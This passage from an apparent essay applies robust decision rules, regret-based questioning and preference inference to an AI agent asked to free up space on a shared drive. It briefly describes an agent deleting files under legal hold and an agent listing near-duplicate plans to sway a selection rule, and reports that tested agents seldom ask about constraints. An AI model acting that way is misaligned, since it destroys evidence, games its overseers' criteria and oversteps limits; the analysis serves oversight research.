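Robust Decision Making (RDM) applies the same idea to policy problems that are too large for a table. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed it at RAND around the turn of the millennium. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, gives its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps:

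1. The people involved list the possible plans, the uncertainties, the measures of success and a model that connects them.
2. A computer runs every plan through the model in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. Analysts search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures in which a plan meets its goals from those in which it misses them.
4. They weigh the plans' strengths and weaknesses against each other, then return to the first step with new plans designed to fix the failures.

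*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022), a philosophical assessment of the method, describes an early application by David Robalino and Lempert. They compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. Their model had far too many possible parameter combinations to test, so a search algorithm chose 1,611 to represent them. Robalino and Lempert then identified the five parameters that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret as those five varied. The combined policy did better than the tax alone when it was at least moderately probable both that climate change would cause high damage and that the economy would break the classical assumptions about learning and returns to scale. Finally, they searched the untested combinations for futures that would overturn this conclusion, and found none.

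An overseer could run an agent on copies of the shared drive in the same way, varying the reading along with facts such as which files are under legal hold and whether the recorded opening dates are correct. If deletion fails mainly when some of the unopened files are under hold, the obvious revision is to check for a hold first, then compress the files if there is none and just remove duplicates otherwise. If checking doesn't lower the scores, this plan scores 70, 60 and 10 under the three readings. It scores at least 10 under every reading, as removing duplicates does, and at least 50 under two, as compressing does.

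Helgeson warns that conditions found by testing one plan may be less useful for judging another. The legal hold explains most of deletion's failures, but archiving also falls short of 50 under reading 1, where there is no hold. The overseer should therefore repeat the third step for each serious candidate.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing harm and include too little planning for when prevention fails. The paper recommends applying the method to AI governance by stress-testing policies across many futures. It also proposes a public registry where companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their planned responses to a shared list of scenarios, so that a public authority could find gaps before a crisis. The scenarios are society-wide emergencies, but a company could build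 a similar library of past misreadings and test each new agent on it.

### How wrong an estimate can be

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate and asks how far it can be wrong before a plan stops being good enough. Write û for the estimate and U(α) for the set of possibilities within a distance α of it. U(0) contains only û, and the set grows as α increases. Then

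robustness(x) = the largest α for which plan x reaches the acceptable level everywhere in U(α)

and the theory favours the plan with the greatest robustness.

Suppose the overseer estimates the chance of a legal hold at 5 per cent, keeps reading 2 at 15 per cent and assigns the remainder to reading 1. Deleting then has an expected value of 80.5 and compressing 65. Both figures fall as the chance of a hold rises:

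| Required expected value | Highest chance of a hold at which deleting meets it | Highest chance at which compressing meets it | More robust plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33.1% | 55.0% | Compress |
| 50 | 21.9% | 26.4% | Compress |
| 60 | 16.4% | 12.1% | Delete |
| 70 | 10.8% | fails at the estimate | Delete |

If the overseer requires 50, the estimate can be too low by 21 percentage points before compressing fails, and by 17 before deleting fails. These margins are useful to a manager, who can judge whether an error of that size is plausible without assigning it a probability.

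The main criticism is that the theory searches only near the estimate. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, concludes that this makes it unsuitable for severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be little more than a guess. His *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) describes the possibilities far from the estimate as a "No Man's Land" with no influence on the result. In the table, for example, deleting is the more robust plan when the requirement is 60. If the chance of a hold were 50 per cent, deleting would have an expected value of about −0.5, against 33.5 for compressing, but neither figure affects the ranking.

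Sniedovich also shows that info-gap's model is a special case of maximin. Maximin can be applied to pairs of a plan and a distance, where each pair's score is the distance if the plan reaches the acceptable level everywhere within that distance, and 0 otherwise. The pair with the highest worst-case score contains the most robust plan.

α has no upper limit, so the search continues outwards until the plan first fails. It stops there however rare or mild the failure is, and nothing beyond that point affects the result. The method therefore suits an overseer whose estimate has some basis, such as the company's records of past legal holds, but is a poor guide if the overseer made up the 5 per cent.

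### Measures that disagree

Coverage, info-gap robustness, maximin and minimax regret all measure robustness, but they can rank the same plans differently. In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) tested ten measures on three water-management problems and calculated how often each pair of measures put two plans in the same order. For 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply, judged across 125 scenarios, maximin and minimax regret gave the same order for only 46 per cent of pairs. For 19 flood-control plans at Lake Como in Italy, judged across 28 scenarios, the figure was 98 per cent.

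The low figure for Adelaide is partly due to ties. Many of the plans did not meet demand in any year of their worst scenario, so maximin ranked them equally, while minimax regret could still rank some above others. The shared drive has both ties and reversals, and the two rules agree on 6 of its 15 pairs of plans, or 40 per cent.

McPhail and colleagues left info-gap theory out of the comparison because it evaluates plans only near an estimate. They also object that it assumes all the uncertain factors grow at the same rate. An overseer using it would have to decide, for instance, how many percentage points of error in the chance of a hold equal a month's error in the files' opening dates. The comparison also omitted coverage, but they cite other studies of water systems where the choice of threshold measure changed the results considerably.

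They recommend matching the measure to the problem. An acceptable level suits a hard requirement, such as a city not running out of water, while regret suits a concern about overspending on infrastructure that turns out to be unneeded. By that standard, the legal hold should be judged against a fixed level, and the choice between deleting and archiving should be judged by regret. This supports applying a minimum acceptable score before comparing regrets.

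### Hidden probabilities

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing relies on the probabilities it is meant to do without. The case for robust satisficing rests partly on the objection that, under maximality and E-admissibility, a single distribution can keep a bad plan on the shortlist. Averaging under a best guess has a similar fault, since it relies on one distribution when the evidence also allows others. Γ-maximin and Hurwicz's rule, applied to expected values, use only the one or two most extreme distributions for each plan. Robust satisficing uses the whole credal set, evaluating a plan by the share of distributions under which it is acceptable.

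It is difficult to define the "share" of distributions under which a plan is good enough. On the narrowed credal set, which caps the probability of a hold at 0.1, compressing has an expected value of at least 50 under every distribution. If all distributions count equally, deleting reaches 50 under 81 per cent of them and archiving under 53 per cent. But counting them equally looks like assigning a probability to each distribution, and Savage pointed out that anyone who does this can average the distributions into one. Here the average gives the three readings probabilities of 47.6, 47.6 and 4.8 per cent. The overseer then has exact probabilities and could compare the plans by expected value, which is 61.9 for compressing, 58.1 for deleting and 51.0 for archiving.

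Mogensen and Thorstad's possible answer is that a probability measure applies to a set of alternatives of which exactly one is true, while a credal set need not contain a correct distribution. Many philosophers who accept imprecise probabilities think it contains none, because the right response to poor evidence is the whole set. On this view, a share of the set is a measure of support, and there is no reason to average the set into a single distribution. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because analysts of deep uncertainty often describe the probabilities as unknown, which implies that correct ones exist.

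They also admit that the answer fails when the rule counts possible states of the world, as RDM usually does, because exactly one of those states is true. Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues noted in 1972 that using a similar measure of robustness is equivalent to giving every possibility the same probability and scoring success as 1 and failure as 0. On the shared drive, a legal hold either exists or doesn't, so counting reading 3 as one of three gives it a weight. The answer may still apply to readings 1 and 2 if the manager never decided between deleting and archiving, because then neither is the true reading. An overseer who counts readings should be prepared to defend equal weights, unless one plan passes under every reading where any other plan passes.

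### Why settle for enough?

An overseer could also look for robustness without setting an acceptable level. Under the domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s and which helped to inspire RDM, the overseer chooses the plan that is best under the largest share of distributions. Compressing is best under 58 per cent of the distributions in the narrowed credal set, deleting under 31 per cent and archiving under 11 per cent. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that Simon's reason for settling for less than the best, that searching takes effort, does not apply when all the options are already known.

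Their own argument comes from voting theory and treats each distribution in the credal set as a voter. The domain criterion is then plurality voting, where each voter picks one favourite, and robust satisficing is approval voting, where each voter picks every acceptable option. Plurality voting can split a majority between similar options. In their example, 60 per cent of voters prefer a combined climate policy to a carbon tax. If the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy, those voters may divide 30 to 30, and the tax wins with 40 per cent. Under approval voting, most people who accept one version would accept the other, so listing both does not help the tax.

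An agent that writes its own list of plans can change the domain criterion's choice by listing two similar versions of one plan. Suppose it proposes two compression tools, one slightly better under reading 1 and the other under reading 2. They could split compressing's 58 per cent into 29 each, and the criterion would then choose deletion, with 31. With an acceptable level of 50, both tools would still pass under every distribution.

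Approval voting is protected from irrelevant options only if the level that counts as acceptable does not depend on the other options. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore criticise the usual practice in RDM of defining an acceptable result as one with small regret. If the overseer accepts regrets of up to 30, compressing passes under all three readings, but under only two once the agent also proposes sealed storage. Lempert and two colleagues defended regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think protection from irrelevant options matters more. They add that a catastrophe nobody could have prevented is still a catastrophe, even though every plan then has a regret of 0.

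Some philosophers use satisficing in a more permissive sense, in which any good-enough option is a rational choice, even if the agent could choose a better one without giving anything up. At level 0, that would allow the agent to do nothing, although removing duplicates is better under every reading. Mogensen and Thorstad avoid this by treating robust acceptability as necessary but not sufficient, so the overseer can still exclude dominated plans.

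The voting argument shows only that approval voting is better than plurality voting in one respect, not that it is the best method. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this the strongest remaining objection, since other voting methods don't need an acceptable level. For example, compressing beats deleting under 69 per cent of the distributions in the narrowed set and beats archiving under 89 per cent, so a rule that picks the winner of pairwise majority contests would choose compressing without an acceptable level. However, such majorities can form a cycle, as the pairwise comparisons of regret did.

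No one can yet tell from practice whether judging plans against a fixed level leads to fewer mistakes in long-term policy than judging them by an average, because the results of those decisions will take decades to appear. A company that runs agents could test this sooner, because it usually learns within days or weeks whether an agent did what someone wanted.

### A robot with 25 versions of its task

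Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, trained agents on several criteria for a task with more than one possible specification. They wrote each specification as a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, such as "place the small plate, but not before the dinner plate". The agent received a belief, meaning a probability for each formula. They defined four ways to satisfy such a belief:

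- Most likely: satisfy the most probable formula.
- Maximum coverage: satisfy as many formulas as possible.
- Minimum regret: maximise the probability-weighted average of satisfaction, with each formula worth 1 if satisfied and −1 if not.
- Chance constrained: keep the most probable formulas until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, drop the rest, and maximise weighted satisfaction of those that remain.

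The name "minimum regret" is misleading because the criterion is an ordinary expected value, not Savage's minimax regret. "Chance constrained" is also misleading, since the agent's chance of failure can exceed δ. This can happen when the formulas that remain conflict, because the agent then satisfies the combination with the most weight.

To train an agent, Shah and colleagues turn each formula into a small machine that tracks what the agent still has to do. They then combine these into one machine that tracks all the formulas and gives a reward at the end, which standard reinforcement learning can use to find a policy. Suppose one formula, with probability 0.3, requires the agent to visit place A and then place B, and another, with probability 0.7, requires only a visit to B. Going straight to B satisfies the second formula but breaks the first, so the "minimum regret" reward is 0.7 − 0.3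 = 0.4. Going to A and then B satisfies both, so the reward is 1. The combined machine can grow exponentially with the number of formulas, though in practice many combinations are impossible.

In a simple simulated world, the criteria led to different plans when formulas conflicted. Two formulas, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, were compatible with each other but not with a third, which had a probability of 0.8. The maximum coverage plan satisfied the two unlikely formulas, while the minimum regret plan satisfied only the likely one. Counting satisfied formulas is therefore a poor rule when the overseer has good evidence about which reading is likelier.

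The main experiment used a robot arm that had to place eight objects on a dinner table, with the dinner plate, small plate and bowl stacked in the right order. From 30 human demonstrations, an earlier program had inferred 25 possible formulas. The true one was among them, but only as the fourth most likely. Shah and colleagues ran each trained policy 20 times on the robot and 20,000 times in simulation:

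| Criterion | Formulas used | Violations on the robot | Violations in simulation | Different placement orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most likely formula left out an ordering rule, so an agent that followed it broke the true specification about half the time. Using only three formulas removed nearly all the violations. None of the three was the true formula, so together they evidently enforced the missing rule. Agents that considered more formulas made fewer mistakes but were mildly conservative, finding fewer ways to lay the table.

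Dropping unlikely formulas worked well here because plans that satisfied the likely ones tended to satisfy the unlikely ones too, and a misplaced bowl does little harm. Neither is true of the shared drive. If the readings have probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, a δ of 0.1 keeps readings 1 and 2 and drops reading 3, the legal hold. With a level of 50, the agent would still compress, since only that plan passes under both remaining readings. With a δ of 0.2, only reading 1 remains, and deleting satisfies it as fully as compressing does. Conformal prediction, which also produces a set of likely answers with a chosen error rate, can exclude a rare but dangerous reading in the same way. An overseer should therefore check what each plan would do under an improbable reading before dropping that reading.

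## Asking which reading is meant

The overseer can treat a question as one more plan. Suppose the agent can find out which reading is correct at a cost of 5 points, for the delay and the interruption, and then carries out the best plan for that reading. Asking then scores 95, 85 and 5 under the three readings. That is at least 5 points more than compressing under every one of them, so asking dominates compressing, which has been the usual compromise. Whether the agent asks still depends on the criterion:

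| Criterion | Best result without asking | Result of asking | Agent asks if the cost is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 43.3 | 61.7 | 23.3 |
| Γ-maximin, narrowed credal set | 57 | 80 | 28 |
| Minimax regret | largest regret 30 | largest regret 5 | 30 |
| Maximin | 10 | 5 | never asks |

Under maximin the agent removes duplicates without asking. The answer might be that there is a legal hold, and removing duplicates is the best plan in that case anyway. In general, the most that a complete answer can be worth under maximin is

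min over r of [max over x of u(x, r)] − max over x of [min over r of u(x, r)]

The first term is the best score available under the least promising reading, and the second is the best score that can be guaranteed without asking. Both are 10 here, so an overseer would not give up even one point for an answer. If the legal department has ruled out a hold, the terms are 90 and 60, and the overseer would give up almost 30 points. A reading under which little is possible can therefore stop an agent from asking about all the others. Minimax regret doesn't have this problem, because a complete answer removes all regret and is worth the whole 30 points.

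An infra-Bayesian agent may also have no reason to learn what people value, depending on how its designer has grouped the possibilities. If all three readings belong to one hypothesis, the criterion is maximin. The agent then assumes the worst reading and has no reason to ask, since the answer could only show how much better than that things are. But if "hold" and "no hold" are separate hypotheses, asking guarantees 85 without a hold and 5 with one. That is at most 5 short of the best guarantee under either hypothesis, while compressing now can fall 25 short. The agent would therefore ask whenever asking lowers the payoff by less than 15.

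### Choosing questions by regret

One question rarely settles which reading is meant, and Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2009, developed a way to choose a series of questions by regret. A Markov decision process models a task as a list of situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what follows, and a reward for each action in each situation. Their agent has the whole model except the rewards, for which it has only upper and lower bounds. Every set of rewards within those bounds is a possible reading.

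Write f for how often a policy takes each action in each situation, with later occasions counting for less. The policy's value under rewards r is then the sum r·f, and its largest regret is

max over r and g of (r·g − r·f)

where g is any rival policy. The program finds the minimax-regret policy by alternating between two steps:

1. Find the policy with the lowest largest regret against a short list of objections. Each objection is a set of rewards together with a rival policy that does well under them.
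2. Search all the allowed rewards for the objection that gives this policy the largest regret. If it is no worse than those already on the list, stop. Otherwise add it and go back to step 1.

The first step is quick, but the second needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every situation, so exact answers are practical only for small problems. A faster approximation had an average error well under 10 per cent.

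The agent's questions take the form "Is the reward for this action in this situation at least b?", with b halfway between the current bounds, so either answer halves the gap. People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, but an interviewer can turn the question into a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. Regan and Boutilier compared two ways to choose which reward to ask about. One picks the reward with the widest gap. The other multiplies each gap by how often the current policy, or the rival policy in the strongest objection, collects that reward, and picks the largest result. If neither policy ever collects a reward, knowing that reward more exactly will not change the regret between them.

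They tested both methods on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, using a simulated user who always answered correctly. With the second method, the agent needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a policy it could prove optimal, and fewer than 50 to reach a near-optimal one. Most of the uncertainty remained, with the gaps still adding up to 67.8 per cent of their original width. Asking about the widest gap reduced that figure to 15.6 per cent, but regret fell more slowly.

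Agents that chose their policies by maximin ended up with much higher regret. After the first few questions they also had lower worst-case values, even though they were trying to maximise those values. A second test, on dividing computing resources between two servers, suggests why. The regret-based agent asked about only 12 per cent of the 900 combinations of situation and action, and its regret was close to zero after 200 questions. The maximin agent's questions covered 68 per cent. It weighted the gaps only by its own cautious policy, so nothing directed it to the rewards a better policy would collect.

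In the shared-drive example, asking two questions can guarantee a lower maximum regret even though neither question does so alone. If the manager says they would rather delete than archive, readings 1 and 3 remain, and the smallest achievable maximum regret is still 30. It is also 30 if the manager prefers archiving, or if the legal department says there is no hold. An agent that asked only when the next answer was certain to reduce its maximum regret would therefore ask neither question. The overseer should compare whole sequences of questions. If each question deducts 5 points, asking the legal department first, and the manager only if there is no hold, scores 90, 80 and 5 under the three readings, for a maximum regret of 10.

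### Asking for permission

An agent can also ask what it may change. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), imagine a robot that has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet, and the others involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot knows that it may change some features of the building and must leave others alone. It hasn't been told about the rest, so it treats them as forbidden until the user says otherwise.

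The robot first discards features that its best route would never change, whatever the user permitted. It may then ask one question about k of the features that remain. The regret of a question Q is how much better a different question of the same size could have turned out:

regret(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [v(Q′, C) − v(Q, C)]

Here C is the set of changes the user would in fact permit, and v(Q, C) is the value of the best policy once the user has answered Q. Suppose the agent on the shared drive already has permission to remove duplicates, which frees 10 gigabytes, and may ask about one other action. Deleting would free 100, archiving 90 and compressing 70. If the agent asks about deleting, the worst case is that the manager forbids it but would have allowed archiving, which loses 80. Asking about archiving or compressing could lose 90 if deleting is the only other action the manager would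 allow, so the agent asks about deleting.

In simulated rooms with ten carpets, this method found the same questions as an exhaustive search, in less time. Its questions had lower maximum regret than those of a greedy rule, especially when there were many relevant carpets. The robot never makes a change without permission, so the choice of question doesn't affect safety, and a bad one only wastes the user's time. Requiring permission is like applying a minimum acceptable score before comparing regrets.

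The method assumes that the agent already has one safe plan to improve on. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops that assumption. Its robot has to find an acceptable plan, or prove that there is none, with as few questions as possible on average. To do this, it needs a probability for each permission.

One of their examples can be applied to the shared drive. Suppose deleting and archiving both need clearance from the legal department, which has a 50 per cent chance, and each also needs separate approval from the manager, which has a 60 per cent chance. Asking the legal department first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both plans. Asking the manager first takes 2.24, even though the manager is more likely to say yes.

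### When the list of plans will change

Using regret to choose questions reduces the number needed, because whatever doesn't matter to the current decision can stay unknown. This is a drawback if the same answers have to be used for later decisions. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked 26 people to compare pairs of results that a transplant system might achieve, such as more years of life gained against fewer deaths on the waiting list. They estimated how much weight each person gave to six such goals, then used the average weights to train a policy for allocating hearts.

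They decided against minimax regret because the available policies change with the supply of donors and with medical practice, and a bound on regret for one set of policies does not generally hold for another. The shared drive has the same problem. An overseer who tolerates a regret of 30 might let the agent compress without asking. Once sealed storage is available, compressing has a regret of 120, so the overseer needs to know which reading is meant.

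Regret can still do the job if the agent measures it over every possible mix of results, at a standard length. Let û be the estimated weights and u any weights that fit the answers so far, both scaled to length 1. The largest regret is then

½ × max over u of ‖û − u‖²

so reducing it to ε²/2 guarantees that the estimate is within ε of the truth. In simulations, however, this took more questions than the method that Zilberstein and colleagues designed for the purpose.

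### A robot that asks when several plans remain

None of these methods says how to turn a language model's own doubts into a decision to ask. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, did this with conformal prediction, which guarantees how often its set of answers contains the right one. For an instruction like "place the bowl in the microwave", with a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter, their robot works as follows:

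1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model picks one of the five as a multiple-choice answer. The probability it gives each letter is its confidence in that option.
3. The robot keeps every option whose confidence is above a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

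Ren and colleagues set the threshold by calibration. They collected 400 scenarios, labelled the right option in each, and recorded 1 minus the model's confidence in that option as an error score. For a target of 85 per cent, they would sort these scores and use the 341st smallest as the threshold, because 0.85 × 401 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341. The robot then keeps every option whose error score is at or below the threshold.

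If a new scenario comes from the same source as the 400, the score of its right option is equally likely to have any rank among the 401 scores. The chance that this score is among the lowest 341, which keeps the option in the set, is at least 341/401, or just over 85 per cent. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, but poor confidence estimates will leave more options in the set, and the agent will ask more often.

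That 85 per cent is an average over all possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set could give less. Ren and colleagues therefore used a stricter threshold that meets the target for 99 per cent of possible sets. For tasks with several steps, they scored each calibration example by its least confident correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

Sometimes several options are acceptable, as when someone asks for a soda and there is both a Coke and a Sprite. Calibration then uses the acceptable option the model is most confident in, and the guarantee is that this option stays in the set. But the robot still asks whenever more than one option remains, even if the person would be happy with either. It can therefore ask unnecessary questions by treating a free choice as if the person had a particular option in mind.

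Two tests on real robots gave these results:

| Task | Target | Robot chose a right plan | Robot completed the task | How often it asked | Completed if it never asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food by a person's tastes | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps | 38% |
| Fetching and disposing of things in a kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks | 51% |

A simpler rule, which added options until the model's total confidence passed a set level, chose the right plan equally often but asked in 72 per cent of steps and 81 per cent of tasks. The robot completed fewer kitchen tasks than it planned correctly because it sometimes dropped things, which the guarantee does not cover. When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the planner still met its target but asked in 86 per cent of tasks. These models are now obsolete, but the guarantee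 would be the same for a current one.

The guarantee counts all errors equally, which is its weak point for an overseer. If 10 per cent of a company's drives are under legal hold, an agent could delete evidence on all of them and still meet a target of 85 per cent. The overseer could set a separate threshold for the option "only remove duplicates", using only calibration drives that were under hold. That option would then stay in the set for a chosen share of such drives. A share of 99 per cent requires at least 99 labelled examples, which a company may not have.

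### Whether current agents ask

Recent agents do stop to ask, but not when an answer is worth most. The agents tested by Ji and colleagues held back hardly more often on live, shared systems than on contained ones. If every value in the overseer's table were ten times as large, a complete answer would be worth 300 points under minimax regret instead of 30, and its value under averaging and Γ-maximin would also grow tenfold. An agent following any of these criteria would ask noticeably more often when the stakes were higher. Most of the agents tested used small models, so stronger ones may do better.

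Huang and colleagues' results point to a second gap. Agents stopped to ask about unclear goals, but unclear constraints had little effect on completion, which suggests that agents seldom asked about them. On the shared drive, such an agent might ask whether to delete or archive but not whether it must keep anything.

An agent could predict the person's answer instead of asking. Zilberstein and colleagues gave language models 13 participants' earlier choices and written explanations, then had the models predict each participant's answers to further comparisons. The best model, GPT-6 Luna, was right 73.1 per cent of the time, or 79.2 per cent when it also received the person's estimated weights. Predictions from the weights alone were right 82.3 per cent of the time. The sample is small, but these results give an overseer little reason to accept a model's guess in place of the person's answer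 when a mistake would be permanent.

### What the answers leave open

People do not always answer consistently. In the heart transplant study, the estimated weights matched 75.8 per cent of participants' answers to ten further questions. Some mismatches may come from the assumption that people add up weighted goals. Many mismatches were near-ties, since agreement rose to 91.2 per cent when the researchers allowed a small margin of error. Regan and Boutilier left unreliable answers to future work, and Ren and colleagues assume in their guarantee that the person always chooses correctly.

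Suppose the manager's answer points to the wrong reading a quarter of the time. Even if every mistake led to the worst of the three recommended plans, the largest expected regret of asking would be 5 + 90/4 = 27.5. This is below the 30 for compressing, so minimax regret still favours asking. But under a legal hold, the agent might delete evidence one time in four. An overseer who has set a minimum acceptable score should require a second confirmation before the agent does anything irreversible.

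Questions also use up attention. Participants in the transplant study answered about 40 questions each, and those who gave up did so after 8.3 questions on average. A manager who had to answer two thirds of an agent's requests, as in the kitchen test, might start approving them without reading them. The 5-point penalty for asking a question should therefore rise with the number the person has already answered that day.

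The most serious limit of asking is that the person asked may not know the answer. The manager can say whether they would rather delete or archive but may not know about the legal hold. If the agent treats their reply as final, asking scores 95 and 85 under the first two readings, but −85 under the third if the reply was "delete". The largest regret from asking is then 95, far more than from compressing without asking. The permission rule that Zhang and colleagues use fails in the same way, because a manager who doesn't know about the hold can sincerely permit the deletion. The agent has to ask each question of someone who would know the answer, and it can do that only if the hold is already on its list of possibilities.

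## How the set of readings is drawn up and how wide it should be

Guarantees have the same limit as questions, since they cover only the readings on the list. The list also affects which plan wins. The table shows what three criteria choose on the shared drive as the overseer adds readings, ending with the one in which a full drive stops the payroll tonight:

| Readings listed | Maximin (guarantee) | Minimax regret (largest regret) | Equal-weight average |
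|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete (100) | Delete (0) | Delete (100) |
| 1 and 2 | Compress (60) | Compress (30) | Compress or delete (65) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Remove duplicates (10) | Compress (30) | Compress (43.3) |
| 1, 2, 3 and payroll | Delete (−80) | Delete (90) | Delete (25) |

Adding readings to the list never improves the best guarantee or reduces the smallest achievable maximum regret. However, all three criteria choose deletion with the shortest list and again with the longest, so the chosen plan does not become steadily more cautious as the list grows. An overseer therefore can't ensure a cautious plan by listing every imaginable reading, and needs some method for deciding which ones to include.

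The simplest method is for a person or a language model to list possible interpretations. The robot's language model, for example, generated four possible next steps and added "an option not listed here". Listing works for ambiguous words, such as "free up", but tends to miss unstated facts.

### Learning from acceptable answers

A company could also collect examples of acceptable work. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, work out when such examples are enough. An existing model proposes k answers to each request, and someone marks the acceptable ones. The learner then receives k answers to a new request and has to pick an acceptable one. Because it needs only one, it doesn't have to discover everything the manager would accept.

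Here a reading specifies which answers are acceptable for every possible request. Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible exactly when the set of readings has a finite alignment dimension. This dimension is defined using pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair respond to the same request. The readings shatter a collection of pairs if, however we pick a winner from each pair, some reading accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. The alignment dimension is the number of pairs in the largest collection the readings shatter.

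Suppose each request concerns a different drive, and the possible answers are to delete or to archive. If the manager wants either deletion everywhere or archiving everywhere, the dimension is 1, because either answer could be the only right one on any single drive, but no reading accepts only deletion on one drive and only archiving on another. One drive with both answers marked is enough to tell which the manager wants. If the manager might want any pattern of deleting and archiving, the dimension equals the number of drives. With unlimited drives it is infinite, and no number of examples is enough, because the marked drives give no information about the next one.

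Now suppose the two possible answers are removing duplicates, which is always acceptable, and archiving, which is acceptable on some drives in an unknown pattern. The dimension is then 0, since archiving is never the only right answer. Learning the whole pattern is still impossible, but the learner needs no examples. It removes duplicates if any proposed answer is to do so. Otherwise all the proposed answers are to archive, so it archives, which is acceptable if any of the proposed answers is.

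For the general case, Hanneke and colleagues train a program to compare an acceptable answer with an unacceptable one. The program then compares every pair of the k new answers, and the learner picks the answer with the most wins. If the program always prefers acceptable answers to unacceptable ones, the winner must be acceptable. If the existing model's answers are acceptable 30 per cent of the time and the learner may be wrong on 5 per cent of requests, thirteen answers per request are enough. The number of marked requests needed grows roughly in proportion to the alignment dimension and to k².

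Worst-case reasoning can fail even where learning is possible. Suppose that on one unknown drive the roles are swapped, so that archiving is always acceptable there and removing duplicates may not be. For any drive without marked examples, one remaining reading accepts only removing duplicates and another accepts only archiving. No answer is acceptable under both, so worst-case reasoning can't select one. But the alignment dimension is only 1. A learner that removes duplicates on every drive without marked examples is wrong on at most one drive, and if requests about that drive are common, the learner will identify it from the examples.

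This counts against the worst-case rule if the overseer cares about the error rate. It counts for less if the exceptional drive is the one under legal hold, because a mistake on that drive could be the one that matters. The theory treats every answer as either acceptable or not, and assumes that the marks are correct and that the true reading is in the starting set. Examples can narrow a set of readings, but someone still has to supply the starting set.

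### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what a person does, usually by assuming that they act optimally apart from random slips. Without such an assumption, every reward function fits the person's behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function together with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any reward and any behaviour, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward.

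Suppose the manager has deleted unopened files every January. This fits a manager who wants the files gone and acts sensibly, one who wants them kept and reliably does the opposite, and one who doesn't care and acts out of habit. More observation won't show which reading is right, because all three would still fit even if an observer knew exactly what the manager would do in every situation.

A natural remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to encode the behaviour itself, and three useless ones need hardly anything more:

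- The person has no preferences, and the planner simply produces the behaviour.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does, and the planner maximises it.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does, and the planner minimises it.

A realistic account of someone's biases is probably longer, because it would have to specify details such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a realistic account from the version in which both the reward and the planner are reversed. These arguments assume a reasonable programming language, and the claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture. The one-line theorem doesn't depend on that assumption or on the conjecture.

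Keeping all these rewards in the set makes a low maximum regret impossible. If the set contains a reward and its negative, a plan's regrets under the two always add up to the gap between the best and worst plans. On the shared drive, reversing reading 1 gives doing nothing 0 and deleting −100. Compressing then has regrets of 30 and 70, and emptying the bins has 80 and 20. Since the sum is always 100, every plan has a regret of at least 50 under one of the two. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved the general result in 2017. With Reg(π, R) for the regret of policy π under reward R, any policy π satisfies

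max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

so some reward always makes a policy lose at least half of the worst possible regret. The result allows every reward function within fixed bounds.

The solution is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and how rationally they pursue it. People can't derive these assumptions from behaviour alone, but they use them constantly and often agree about each other's mistakes. Assuming that the manager usually does roughly what they want rules out the reversed reading. Asking questions relies on a similar assumption, since an answer is also behaviour. An assumption that is too strong also causes errors. If the overseer assumes that the manager makes only random slips, ten years of deletions look like strong evidence that the manager wants deletion, even if the manager forgot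 about legal holds every time.

### When the first choice is irreversible

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) uses the term "proportional regret" for normalised regret, the share of the gap between the best and worst policies that a given policy loses. Turner proves that if the set contains a reward and its reverse, every policy has a normalised regret of at least one half under some reward in the set. By contrast, the largest normalised regret for compressing was only 33 across the three original readings. A set of several readings can therefore be manageable, but not if it contains opposites.

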